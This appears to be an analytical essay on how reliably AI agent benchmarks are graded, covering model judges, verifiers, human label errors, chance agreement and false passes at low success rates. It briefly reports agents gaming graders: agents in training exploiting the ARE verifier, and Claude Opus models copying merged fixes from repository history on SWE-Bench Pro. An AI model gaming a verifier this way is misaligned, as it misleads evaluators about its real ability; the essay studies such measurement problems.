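Model judges do better when they have less to decide. Meta's *ARE* (2025) describes a verifier for agents that work on a simulated phone with apps for email, messages and a calendar. People recorded the actions needed to complete each task, and the verifier compares these with every agent action that changed something, such as sending an email. A program checks exact details, including which email the agent answered and whether the actions came in a permitted order. A model judge decides only flexible matters, such as whether two messages mean the same thing.

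The researchers tested this verifier on 450 human-labelled rollouts and compared it with a judge that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B.

| Grader | Agreement with labels | Share of passes that were correct | Share of successes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checks and narrow judge questions | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |

These figures imply that about a third of the rollouts succeeded and that the judge alone passed roughly one in three of the failed ones. The combined verifier passed fewer than one in a hundred of them.

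This is a favourable case because the designers wrote each task to have only one acceptable set of actions. If the recorded solution uses the Chats app, an agent that sends the same text through the Messages app fails. The labels gave the verdict the verifier should return under these rules, so checking the verifier against them would not reveal a rule that is too strict. The researchers also had to add a check on the agent's messages after agents in training learned to exploit the verifier.

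In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions about runs by one model. When the judge graded the runs twice, its two sets of decisions differed from each other almost as often as either differed from the human judgments. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 200 cases. Model judges agreed well with the annotators on specific questions, such as whether an agent had misused files, but had trouble determining whether the agent had followed all its instructions over a long log.

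### Errors in the human labels

All these error rates except Mohammadi's depend on human labels, which also contain mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* took the 30 rollouts it re-examined from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web-agent rollouts labeled by human experts. The 8 false passes were therefore mistakes by these experts, not by a model judge, the Universal Verifier or the benchmarks' own programs.

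One expert reread a random sample of 30 rollouts that had been graded successful and had ended within their step limit, and found that 8 had failed. In one of them, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one that showed a phone screen. The 95% interval for the error rate is about 12% to 46%, and a second expert might have disagreed about some of the cases.

According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), AgentRewardBench used these labels to conclude that rule-based checks under-report agents' success. If a substantial share of the labelled successes are really failures, some of the checks' rejections were correct. AgentRewardBench also found that no model judge exceeded 70% precision, so the experts had failed at least 30% of the runs that each judge passed. The true share of wrongly passed runs would be higher if the experts were also too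 lenient.

People may also change their labels after seeing a judge's verdict. Annotators first labeled the 106 external rollouts without the Universal Verifier's output, then saw its verdict and reasons. They changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. These changes lowered the verifier's measured rate of false fails from 62% to 35%. The external error rates in the earlier table use the revised labels.

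Some of the changed labels were clearly corrections. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions. An annotator passed the agent because it had set the right filters, then noticed a cheaper car in the results. But annotators may also defer to a detailed explanation, and the study had no independent check of the changed labels.

The revised labels also affect the developers' conclusion that the judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Before the annotators saw the judge's output, the judge matched their combined labels on 79% of rollouts, and two annotators matched each other on 79.6%. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.39 between the judge and the combined labels and 0.57 between annotators, where 1 is perfect.

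Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate even a perfect judge can appear. Suppose two annotators err independently, each at a rate *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree at a rate of (1 − *e*)² + *e*². If they agree on 79.6% of rollouts, each is wrong on about 11.5%, and a perfect judge would match either of them on only about 88.5%. In Dücker and colleagues' study, two bankers agreed on 92.1% of criteria, which gives a limit of about 96%. A senior reviewer then settled their disagreements, which should raise the limit.

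Annotators' mistakes are not always independent. Two annotators may both wrongly pass a run that looks convincing, and their agreement then makes the labels seem more reliable than they are. A judge that makes the same mistake is marked correct, so its measured accuracy can exceed its real accuracy. A statistical correction for the judge's errors would not remove this problem if it estimated the error rates from the same labels.

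## What disagreement between a judge and a verifier measures

Reliable human labels are expensive, so auditors sometimes count how often two automated graders disagree. Datacurve did this when it released DeepSWE in May 2026. Its results led to the claim that SWE-Bench Pro grades about a third of attempts wrongly.

Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran several model configurations three times on every task. The benchmark's verifier graded each attempt, and a language model then judged whether the patch solved the problem. The judge received the record of the agent's run, the reference solution and the verifier's output.

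| Share of all trials | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier passed, judge rejected | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Verifier failed, judge accepted | 24% | 1.1% |
| Any disagreement | 32% | 1.4% |

Datacurve's post mentions ten configurations in one place and nine in another, which would give 900 or 810 trials per benchmark. If Datacurve left out no trials, it probably judged nine configurations on SWE-Bench Pro and ten on DeepSWE, because only those totals fit the reported percentages. For SWE-Bench Pro, 69 out of 810 rounds to 8.5%, but no whole number out of 900 does. For DeepSWE, 3 out of 900 rounds to 0.3%, but no whole number out of 810 does. With those totals, the graders disagreed on about 260 of 810 trials on SWE-Bench Pro and 13 of 900 on DeepSWE.

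These trials are not independent, because all attempts at a task face the same tests. If the graders disagreed on either all or none of the attempts at each task, the sample would effectively be 30 tasks, and the 95% interval around 32% would run from about 19% to 50%. With 810 independent trials, it would run from 29% to 36%. The correct interval is probably between these two in width. Even with 30 independent observations, the upper limit for DeepSWE would be about 14%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the benchmarks.

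Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result because it sells training data and was comparing its own benchmark with a competitor's. According to Shi, the company also wants benchmarks that can show whether its data improves models, and DeepSWE has since replaced a SWE-Bench Pro component in Artificial Analysis's coding index. But Datacurve published its tasks, the agents' runs and its evaluation software, so others can check the work.

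According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company acknowledged that a model rather than human reviewers assigned the verdicts, and that about 90 trials per model on each benchmark is a modest sample. The article adds that the results need independent reproduction.

### A quarter of all trials, not of correct solutions

VentureBeat also reports that SWE-Bench Pro's verifiers "rejected correct implementations 24% of the time". The 24% is a share of all trials, including those in which the agent's work was wrong, though the wording suggests a share of correct solutions.

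The 24% and 8.5% are shares of all trials, since they add up to the overall disagreement rate of 32%, apart from rounding. If 24% were instead the share of correct attempts that the verifier rejected, and 8.5% the share of incorrect attempts that it accepted, the disagreement rate would be a weighted average of the two and could not exceed 24%. The DeepSWE figures also add up (0.3% and 1.1% make 1.4%).

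To find the share of correct solutions that fail, one also needs the verifier's pass rate. Suppose it passed half of the trials.

| Per 100 trials | Verifier passed | Verifier failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepted** | 41.5 | 24 | 65.5 |
| **Judge rejected** | 8.5 | 26 | 34.5 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the judge was always right and the verifier passed 50% of attempts, the verifier rejected 24 of every 65.5 correct attempts (37%) and accepted 8.5 of every 34.5 incorrect ones (25%). The common reading therefore makes the verifier look better than Datacurve's figures imply. The two rates would be 43% and 19% if the verifier passed 40% of attempts, and 32% and 35% if it passed 60%.

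Low success rates on DeepSWE explain little of why its disagreement rate is lower, although two graders can easily agree that a failed attempt has failed. Even if agents succeeded on only 30% of trials, a verifier with error rates of 37% and 25% would disagree with a perfect judge on about 28% of all trials.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises US makers of medical devices not to call the results sensitivity and specificity. It recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead, with the full table of counts. With the assumed pass rate, SWE-Bench Pro's verifier agreed with the judge on 63% of the attempts that the judge accepted (positive agreement) and 75% of those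 that it rejected (negative agreement).

### From disagreement to verifier error

The 32% is the verifier's error rate only if the judge was right whenever the two differed and both were right whenever they agreed. The judge's verdict also has to be independent of the verifier's.

Judges are often wrong when they disagree with a verifier. Wei and colleagues blamed the verifier in 76 of 159 disagreements on desktop tasks. If the same proportion held on SWE-Bench Pro, the disagreements there would reflect verifier errors on about 15% of trials, not 32%. The proportion could well be higher on SWE-Bench Pro, because OpenAI and others have independently found many unfair tests in it. But OpenAI's estimate that 30% of the tasks are broken doesn't confirm the 32% figure, because agents pass many broken tasks and an attempt at a broken task can deserve to fail.

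The judge and the verifier disagreed on only 1.4% of the DeepSWE trials, so either these trials were unusually easy to judge or the judge tended to make the same mistakes as the verifier. If two graders make mistakes independently, and each is right more often than not, they disagree at least as often as either one is wrong. Independent mistakes would therefore mean that the judge was wrong on at most 1.4% of the trials, a much lower error rate than researchers have measured for almost any other model judge.

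The judge saw the verifier's output, so the two may share mistakes. The FDA advises against comparing a test with any procedure that uses the test's own result, since this tends to exaggerate agreement. The revised labels in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* suggest that people may be influenced in the same way.

Showing the judge the test output could also increase disagreement on SWE-Bench Pro and reduce it on DeepSWE. On SWE-Bench Pro, an error message about a missing helper function that does not appear in the prompt is a clue that the test is unfair. On DeepSWE, a failed test of requested behaviour looks like good evidence against the patch, and passed tests look like good evidence for it. Datacurve could measure the effect by rerunning the judge on the same trials without the output and counting how many verdicts change.

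The reference solution may also have influenced the judge. A reference solution helps a judge notice missing requirements, but a judge that treats it as the only standard may reject a valid alternative, as an inherited test does.

A judge can make the same mistakes as the verifier even if it sees none of the verifier's output. DeepSWE's verifiers gave full marks to some of the incomplete patches that Zhang and colleagues tried. A model judge could overlook the same kind of omission, particularly if the judge resembles the model that wrote the patch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make similar mistakes, and more so when they are accurate or come from the same developer.

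Using a different type of grader may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", another kind of automated judge. The two types agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Some of these apparent errors may reflect unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters, and the study could not separate the causes.

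A judge can also reject a patch that works because the agent copied it. SWE-Bench Pro's containers included the project's later history, so an agent could find the merged fix there and copy it. According to VentureBeat, the judge marked more than 12% of trials by each of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 as "CHEATED" for this reason. With about 90 trials per model, that is at least 22 trials across the two models, or about a third of the 69 that the verifier passed and the judge rejected.

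The merged fix is correct, so the verifier graded the code in these trials correctly. If all of these trials are among the 69 false passes, removing them would lower false passes from 8.5% of trials to about 6%.

Reports of the copying also use different denominators. VentureBeat says copied fixes made up 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Shi gives the same percentages for how often the models tried to recover the fix. VentureBeat's version fits the other figures better. If copied fixes made up 12% of Opus 4.6's trials and 25% of its passes, the model passed about 48% of its trials.

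### Agreement that arises by chance

A high agreement rate can also mean very little. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) asked agents where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python repositories, to learn whether the agents had found each answer in the files or recalled it from training.

A program and a model judge each graded the same 1,917 runs. The program marked an answer "grounded" if every name, file path and number in it had appeared in the output of the agent's tools. The judge read the whole run and decided whether the evidence in it supported every claim in the answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of the runs.

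However, both graders rejected most answers. The judge labeled only 6.4% of them grounded, and the program 20.9%. Two graders assigning labels at random in these proportions would both label the answer "grounded" on 1.3% of runs (0.064 × 0.209) and "not grounded" on 74.0% (0.936 × 0.791), so they would agree on about 75.4% of runs. A program that rejected every answer would agree with Elkoussy and Perez's program on 79.1% of runs, more often than the judge did.

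Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or 0.09.

The published percentages are also enough to reconstruct the full table, up to rounding.

| Share of runs | Program: grounded | Program: not grounded |
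|---|---|---|
| **Judge: grounded** | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| **Judge: not grounded** | 18.4% | 75.2% |

The program rejected about 60% of the answers that the judge accepted, so the table does not support Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats the program's criterion as necessary but not sufficient. If the criterion were necessary, the program would have accepted all of those answers.

Some of the disagreement comes from the two graders applying different standards. A refusal that names no function or file automatically passes the verifier, because there is nothing to look up. A low kappa cannot show which grader is wrong, or whether the two were measuring the same thing.

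Kappa also changes with the proportion of successes, even if neither grader changes. In an example from the FDA, two tests agree on 95.9% of 220 patients, of whom 23% have the condition. With four times as many healthy patients and everything else the same, overall agreement rises to 97.5%, but positive agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8% and kappa from 0.87 to 0.81. The same pair of graders can therefore seem to agree better or worse on a harder benchmark, depending on the measure, just because fewer agents succeed. The FDA discourages reporting overall agreement or kappa alone, because neither shows the direction of the disagreements.

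Assuming a 50% pass rate, kappa in Datacurve's audit would be about 0.35 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.97 for DeepSWE. The contrast between the benchmarks therefore remains after correcting for chance agreement, but the correction does not remove errors that the judge and verifier share.

### Why rechecking only the disagreements is not enough

If people review only the trials on which the graders differ and correct the wrong verdicts, every mistake the graders share remains. Medical statisticians call this method discrepant resolution, and the FDA rejects it as a way to estimate accuracy because of these remaining mistakes, even when the reviewer is always right.

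In the FDA's example, which again has 220 patients, a new test and an older one disagree on nine patients, and a definitive test supports the new one on eight of them. If the researchers correct the older test's results for those nine and assume that the other 211 are right, the new test seems to detect 45 of 46 patients with the condition, or 98%. In fact, 51 patients have the condition and the new test detects 44 of them, or 86%. Both tests missed the same six patients, whom nobody rechecked because the tests agreed.

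Corrections of this kind can only raise the apparent agreement, because they move cases out of the disagreeing cells and never into them. The FDA notes that the apparent agreement would improve even if a coin flip replaced the definitive test.

A third grader that also makes mistakes helps even less. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a medical study, applied a third test to 86 results on which two others differed. The third test agreed with the new test 55 times and the older one 31 times. The researchers did not reclassify any results, because the third test could also be wrong and they had used it only where the other two disagreed.

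Asking the same model judge to grade a patch again adds very little information, because a judge that misreads the patch usually repeats the error. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models each decide ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and prompt.

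Different models are more useful as judges, but their errors are not fully independent either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and a stronger correlation among accurate frontier models, including those from different companies. It recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find the judges' shared mistakes before relying on a consensus.

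OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro has a similar gap, although it examined tasks rather than trials. Both of its reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they cannot show how many of the other 445 public tasks are broken.

To estimate the verifier's error rate, reviewers need to examine some of the agreements as well as the disagreements. They could recheck every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, then give each sampled agreement more weight to represent the ones they didn't read. The sample should include trials that both graders passed, which can reveal false passes, and trials that both failed, which can reveal false fails. Reviewers should see agreements and disagreements mixed together, without either grader's verdict, so that they don't defer to a grader or assume that an agreed verdict is right.

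Shared mistakes matter most when disagreement is rare. On DeepSWE, the graders agreed on about 887 trials. If 5% of those verdicts were wrong, there would be 44 shared errors, more than three times the number of disagreements. The verifier's real error rate would then be 5% to 6% instead of at most 1.4%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same 5% would add about 27 errors to the up to 260 errors among the disagreements.

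A small sample can only partly rule this out. If reviewers checked 100 agreed verdicts on DeepSWE and found no mistakes, up to 3% of all such verdicts could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. That would be about 27 trials, twice the number of disagreements. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, the limit would fall to about 1%, or nine trials.

### Errors that differ between models

Datacurve also broke its SWE-Bench Pro results down by model. The judge found false fails in 19% to 28% of trials by variants of GPT-5. It found improper passes in about 13% of trials by two Claude Opus models. The copied fixes probably account for a large part of these passes.

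Grading errors do not necessarily change a ranking. If a verifier rejects 37% of correct work and accepts 25% of incorrect work from every agent, an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks will score about 52%, and one that succeeds on 50% will score about 44%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 8, but the better agent still leads unless random variation reverses the order.

Grading errors can change the ranking of agents when they affect some agents more than others. Suppose Agent A really solves 60% of its tasks and Agent B solves 55%. The verifier rejects 37% of each agent's correct work, which lowers A's score by 22 points and B's by 20. Improper passes add 5 points to A's score and 13 to B's, because B often copies the merged fix. A scores 43% and B scores 48%, so B leads by five points even though it solves fewer tasks.

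The differences in false fails among the GPT-5 variants are weaker evidence of unequal treatment. These are again shares of all trials, and a stronger model has more correct attempts for the verifier to reject. If the verifier rejected 37% of every model's correct attempts, a model that solved 51% of its tasks would have false fails on 19% of its trials, and one that solved 76% would have them on 28%. The whole range could therefore reflect differences in ability. With 90 trials per model, a nine-point difference could also easily arise by chance. The average for all models was 24%, near the middle of the GPT-5 range, so these figures do not show that the verifier was harsher on GPT models than on others.

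There is better evidence that rates of improper passes differ between models. VentureBeat reports that the audit found no copying by GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 and a rate of around 1% for Gemini models, compared with more than 12% for the two Opus models. These rates reflect how the agents behaved when the answer was available, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The judge's own errors can also be uneven across models. In the comparisons by Podivilov and colleagues, judges tended to prefer agents from their own model family. A judge with this bias would accept more patches that the verifier rejected when they came from related agents, making the verifier look unfair to that family. A blind human review, broken down by model, would help distinguish judge bias from verifier bias.

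On DeepSWE's first version, GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher than the next model, GPT-5.4, and 16 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro were much closer together. Copying may have helped narrow the gap between GPT and Claude on the older benchmark. But DeepSWE has longer tasks and shorter prompts, so the two leaderboards could differ even if both benchmarks graded every attempt correctly.

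## When grading errors can account for most of a small success rate

If a grader wrongly passes 1% of incorrect attempts, the score of an agent that solves half of its tasks hardly changes. For an agent that solves only 1% of its tasks, the same error rate can produce about half of the passes, because almost all attempts are incorrect and the grader can mistakenly pass any of them.

### The observed rate and the share of real passes

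Passes come from two groups of attempts. Correct attempts make up a share of the total equal to the true success rate, and the grader passes a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. The remaining attempts are incorrect, and the grader passes a fraction of those equal to one minus its specificity. Adding the two gives

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

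Only the first term consists of real passes, so

share of passes that are real = (sensitivity × true rate) / observed pass rate.

If an agent makes 10,000 attempts and 100 are correct, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false pass rate of 1% passes 90 of the correct attempts and 99 of the 9,900 incorrect ones. The observed success rate is 1.89%, nearly twice the true rate of 1%, and only 90 of the 189 passes (48%) are correct attempts. The table applies the same grader to other agents.

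| True rate | Observed rate | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 99% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 83% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 65% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 31% |
| 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

Half of the passes are false when the two terms of the formula are equal. At low success rates, the second term is close to the false pass rate, so most passes are false whenever the observed success rate is less than about twice the false pass rate. This rule does not require knowing the sensitivity.

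In the last row of the table, no attempt is correct, so the observed rate equals the false pass rate. An agent that gave empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, and for this reason the score reflects the verifier more than the agent.

### Seven passes in 452 trials

A hypothetical agent attempts each of 113 tasks four times, which is how the DeepSWE leaderboard tests each model, according to Epoch AI. It passes 7 of the 452 trials, or 1.5%. Could grading errors account for all 7 passes?

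If every attempt is incorrect and the verifier has a false pass rate of 1%, the expected number of passes is 452 × 0.01, or about 4.5. The number will vary by chance. If the trials are independent, the probability of exactly *k* false passes is

C(452, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(452 − *k*),

where C(452, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of 452. Adding this up for 0 to 6 passes and subtracting the total from one gives the probability of 7 or more, which is about 17%. Seven passes are therefore weak evidence that the agent solved anything. Nine would be better evidence, since 9 or more false passes would occur only about 4% of the time.

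The probability that all seven passes are false also depends on how plausible it was beforehand that the agent could solve such tasks, so the 17% is not that probability.

The result changes quickly with the false pass rate.

| False pass rate | Expected false passes | Chance of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | about 1 in 2 million |
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4.5 | 17% |
| 2% | 9.0 | 80% |

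If the false pass rate is 0.1%, at least some of the seven passes are almost certainly real. If it is 2%, seven passes is fewer than an agent with no ability would get on average. Interpreting the score therefore requires knowing the false pass rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

### Exact intervals and audits that find no errors

The usual 95% interval for a rate is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 7 passes in 452, it runs from 0.4% to 2.7%. This method assumes that chance variation is symmetric, which is a poor approximation for small counts. For one pass in 452, the lower limit would be negative, and for no passes, the interval would have zero width.

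An exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly. For 7 passes in 452, it runs from 0.6% to 3.2%. If the true pass rate were 0.6%, 7 or more passes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 3.2%, 7 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The interval describes the pass rate as graded, including false passes, so its lower limit does not show that the agent can solve 0.6% of the tasks.

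An auditor can estimate the false pass rate by running the verifier on attempts already known to be incorrect. Suppose the verifier rejects all 90 such attempts. If its false pass rate is *f*, the probability of this result is (1 − *f*)^90, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3.3%. At 95% confidence, the audit therefore rules out only rates above about 3.3%. Finding no errors in *n* attempts gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*.

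A false pass rate of 3.3% would produce about 15 false passes in 452 trials, twice the agent's total number of passes. The audit of 90 attempts therefore adds almost nothing, because the score alone limits the false pass rate to about 3%. If the rate were higher, the verifier would have passed more of the agent's incorrect attempts.

Reading the seven passes is much easier than showing that the expected number of false passes is below one. To show that, an auditor would need to test the grader on about 1,350 incorrect attempts, three times the number of trials, and find no false passes.

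### Why four runs of one task are not four independent trials

Runs of the same task are not independent, as in Datacurve's audit, because the same verifier grades them all. An agent that repeats a mistake the verifier misses can get several false passes. Real successes also cluster within tasks.

In an extreme case, the verifiers for 1% of tasks accept everything and the others accept only correct work. The average false pass rate is still 1%, but false passes now come in groups of four.

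| Verifier with a 1% false pass rate | Chance of no false passes | Chance of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Errors independent across 452 trials | 1% | 17% |
| Errors shared by all four runs of a task | 32% | 31% |

When false passes cluster in a few tasks, a sample is more likely to contain either none or many. A sample of 113 tasks may well contain no faulty verifier, in which case all seven passes are real, but two faulty verifiers are enough to produce eight false passes.

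Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For the 452 trials, this is about 181 if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 1, it is 113, and the interval for the observed rate widens to roughly 0.15% to 5.9%.

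Audits have the same weakness. If the 90 incorrect attempts came from 30 tasks and the verifier always gave the same grade to attempts at the same task, the upper limit would be about 9.5% instead of 3.3%.

The number of tasks the passes came from therefore matters. If all seven came from two tasks, inspecting those two verifiers might show whether the passes were valid. If they came from seven different tasks and were all false, each would need a separate explanation.

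### How repeated attempts accumulate false passes

Some benchmarks report pass@*k*, the share of tasks that an agent passes in at least one of *k* attempts. If an agent never solves a task and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.99^*k*. This is 4% for 4 attempts and 47% for 64. With 64 attempts per task on a benchmark of 113 tasks, an agent that solved nothing would appear to solve about 54.

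False passes accumulate less if they are concentrated in a few faulty verifiers. In the extreme case above, only 1% of tasks could yield a false pass, however often the agent tried. Real benchmarks fall between the two cases. An agent that varies its approach after each rejection would probably find more of a verifier's weaknesses than one that repeats the same patch.

Even with a perfect verifier, counting a task as solved after one success in several attempts makes an agent look more reliable than it is. In ReviveBench, Liu, Dai and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 passed each of the ten software-restoration tasks in at least one run, but succeeded in 26 of its 34 runs overall, or 76%. It needed six runs to get two successes on the molecular-graphics program PyMOL.

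Developers also try to improve results by having a model repeat a task until a verifier accepts its work. Stroebl and colleagues showed in 2024 that false passes limit the accuracy this method can reach, as Liu, Dai and colleagues note. This limit follows from the formula for the share of real passes, because extra attempts make the verifier more likely to accept something but do not make an accepted attempt more likely to be correct.

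Suppose the verifier from the first table grades two tasks. On the easy one, half of the agent's attempts are correct, so it soon gets a pass, and 99% of passes are real. On the hard one, only one attempt in 1,000 is correct. The agent has about a 50% chance of getting at least one pass on the hard task in 64 attempts, but only 8% of passes on that task are real. The agent passes the easy tasks within a few attempts, so most of the passes added by further attempts come from the hard tasks, and most of those are false.

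### When every test has to pass

Requiring each attempt to pass many tests makes false passes rarer, but every added test is another chance to reject correct work.

Suppose a task has 500 tests, and each wrongly fails a correct program 0.1% of the time. If these errors are independent, a correct program has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of passing all the tests, so the verifier rejects 39% of correct programs.

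Errors in real test suites are not independent. A program that prints numbers with a different precision may fail fifty tests at once. For a given error rate per test, this clustering means that fewer correct programs are rejected, so the 39% is closer to a worst case. But it shows why a suite with very few bad tests can still have poor sensitivity.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is a real benchmark with very large test suites, and agents scored zero on it. In each task, agents get a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. They can run the original but not read its code, and they have no internet access. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter and the video software FFmpeg. There are 248,853 tests in total, with a median of 770 per task, and an agent solves a task only if its program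 passes every test.

None of the nine models in the study solved a task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks (six programs). Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level on 2.5% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%, while the Gemini and GPT models did not reach it on any task. These results are from May 2026 and do not include later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

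Of the two kinds of grading error, only false fails could explain a score of zero. If each test independently had a 0.1% chance of wrongly failing a correct program, a task that required passing 770 tests would reject 54% of correct programs. Keeping that share below 5% would require each test to wrongly fail no more than about one correct program in 15,000.

Yang and colleagues took several precautions against such errors. They discarded tests that the original program failed even once and tests that a dummy program passed. They also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. An agent that is unsure how the program should respond to an input can run the original to find out.

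Most failures on ProgramBench are therefore probably graded correctly, though by a demanding standard. The prompt asks for the same behaviour as the original, so a program that differs on one unusual input does not fully meet the requirement. A user might still find that program adequate and consider a score of zero too harsh.

The score also has statistical uncertainty. With no passes in 200 tasks, the upper limit on the pass rate is about 1.5%. If the verifiers rejected 54% of correct programs, a true success rate of up to about 3.2% would fit the result.

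The share of tests passed gives more detail but is hard to interpret. A program that passes 95% of 770 tests can still fail 38, and Yang and colleagues warn that even one failure can indicate a fundamental flaw. They consider the share useful only for comparing models.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 tasks that follow the same idea as ProgramBench, with more checks on how the tasks are made. Vetto had audited the released ProgramBench tasks and found recurring problems, including duplicate tests and answers leaking into the agent's environment. For Vetto's own tasks, five models write tests in up to 15 separate attempts. Software removes unstable tests and tests that the original program fails. Other agents look for leaks, unfair tests and ways to cheat, and people make the final decisions.

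Removing duplicate tests mainly changes the average share of tests passed, because an agent would otherwise receive credit several times for the same behaviour. It hardly affects the number of fully solved tasks, since a program that passes a stable test also passes an exact copy. Removing unstable or unfair tests affects that number more, because a correct program can fail just one of them and so not count as a full solution.

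Vetto's set is a quarter the size of the original, which makes very low scores less precise. An agent that solved none of the 50 tasks could still have an underlying success rate of up to 5.8%. An agent that solved one would score 2%, with an exact interval from 0.05% to about 11%.

### Random variation and computing resources

Scores also vary even when every verdict is correct, because an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) measured this variation with 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible.

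An unstable test, by contrast, can pass a patch on one run and fail it on another, so at least one of those results is wrong. Evaluators can separate this variation from variation in the agent's work by grading a saved patch several times. Any change in the result then comes from the verifier or its environment, because the patch is the same each time.

More trials reduce random variation but not systematic grading error. If the agent in the example ran ten times as many trials and passed 70 of 4,520, the interval around 1.5% would be much narrower. A 1% false pass rate would produce only about 45 passes, so it could no longer plausibly explain all 70. But a 1.5% false pass rate could, and more trials would not rule that out.

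The computer that runs the agent can also change the score. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, the results did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) traces this to memory limits. Anthropic's cluster stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the memory the benchmark recommends for each task, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

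Anthropic then ran the same model on the same tasks with six levels of resources. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limits to 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended amount, and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate did not change significantly up to three times the recommended amount, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Between that level and no limit, it rose by almost 4 percentage points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. In total, the success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strict limits.

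The gain at generous settings comes from extra memory that lets agents use methods that would otherwise be impossible, not from correcting wrong verdicts. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some agents first install a large set of Python packages, and the container crashes during installation if it has little memory. Other agents write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. The two settings therefore test slightly different abilities.

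The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 tasks with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

Limits on an agent's turns can have a similar effect. In ReviveBench, the model GLM-5.3 flash produced a circuit simulator that failed all ten test circuits when the model was limited to 100 turns, but the model passed the task with 200.

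Infrastructure errors usually turn successes into failures, so they are unlikely to produce the passes in a score close to zero. They also remove few successes at such scores. If they stopped 5.8% of the 452 trials in the example, 26 trials would be lost. At a pass rate of 1.5%, those trials would have included 0.4 passes on average.

Some evaluators leave these errors out of the score. According to Epoch AI, the DeepSWE leaderboard does so, and Liu, Dai and colleagues excluded 37 of 215 runs because they ended in connection or quota errors. Excluding such runs is reasonable if they are a random sample, but long runs have more time to hit such errors and may come from harder tasks. Leaving out whole tasks also changes the score. A model that passed 70% of the 477 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI has used would score 66.8% if the other 23 counted as failures.

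### When almost every attempt passes

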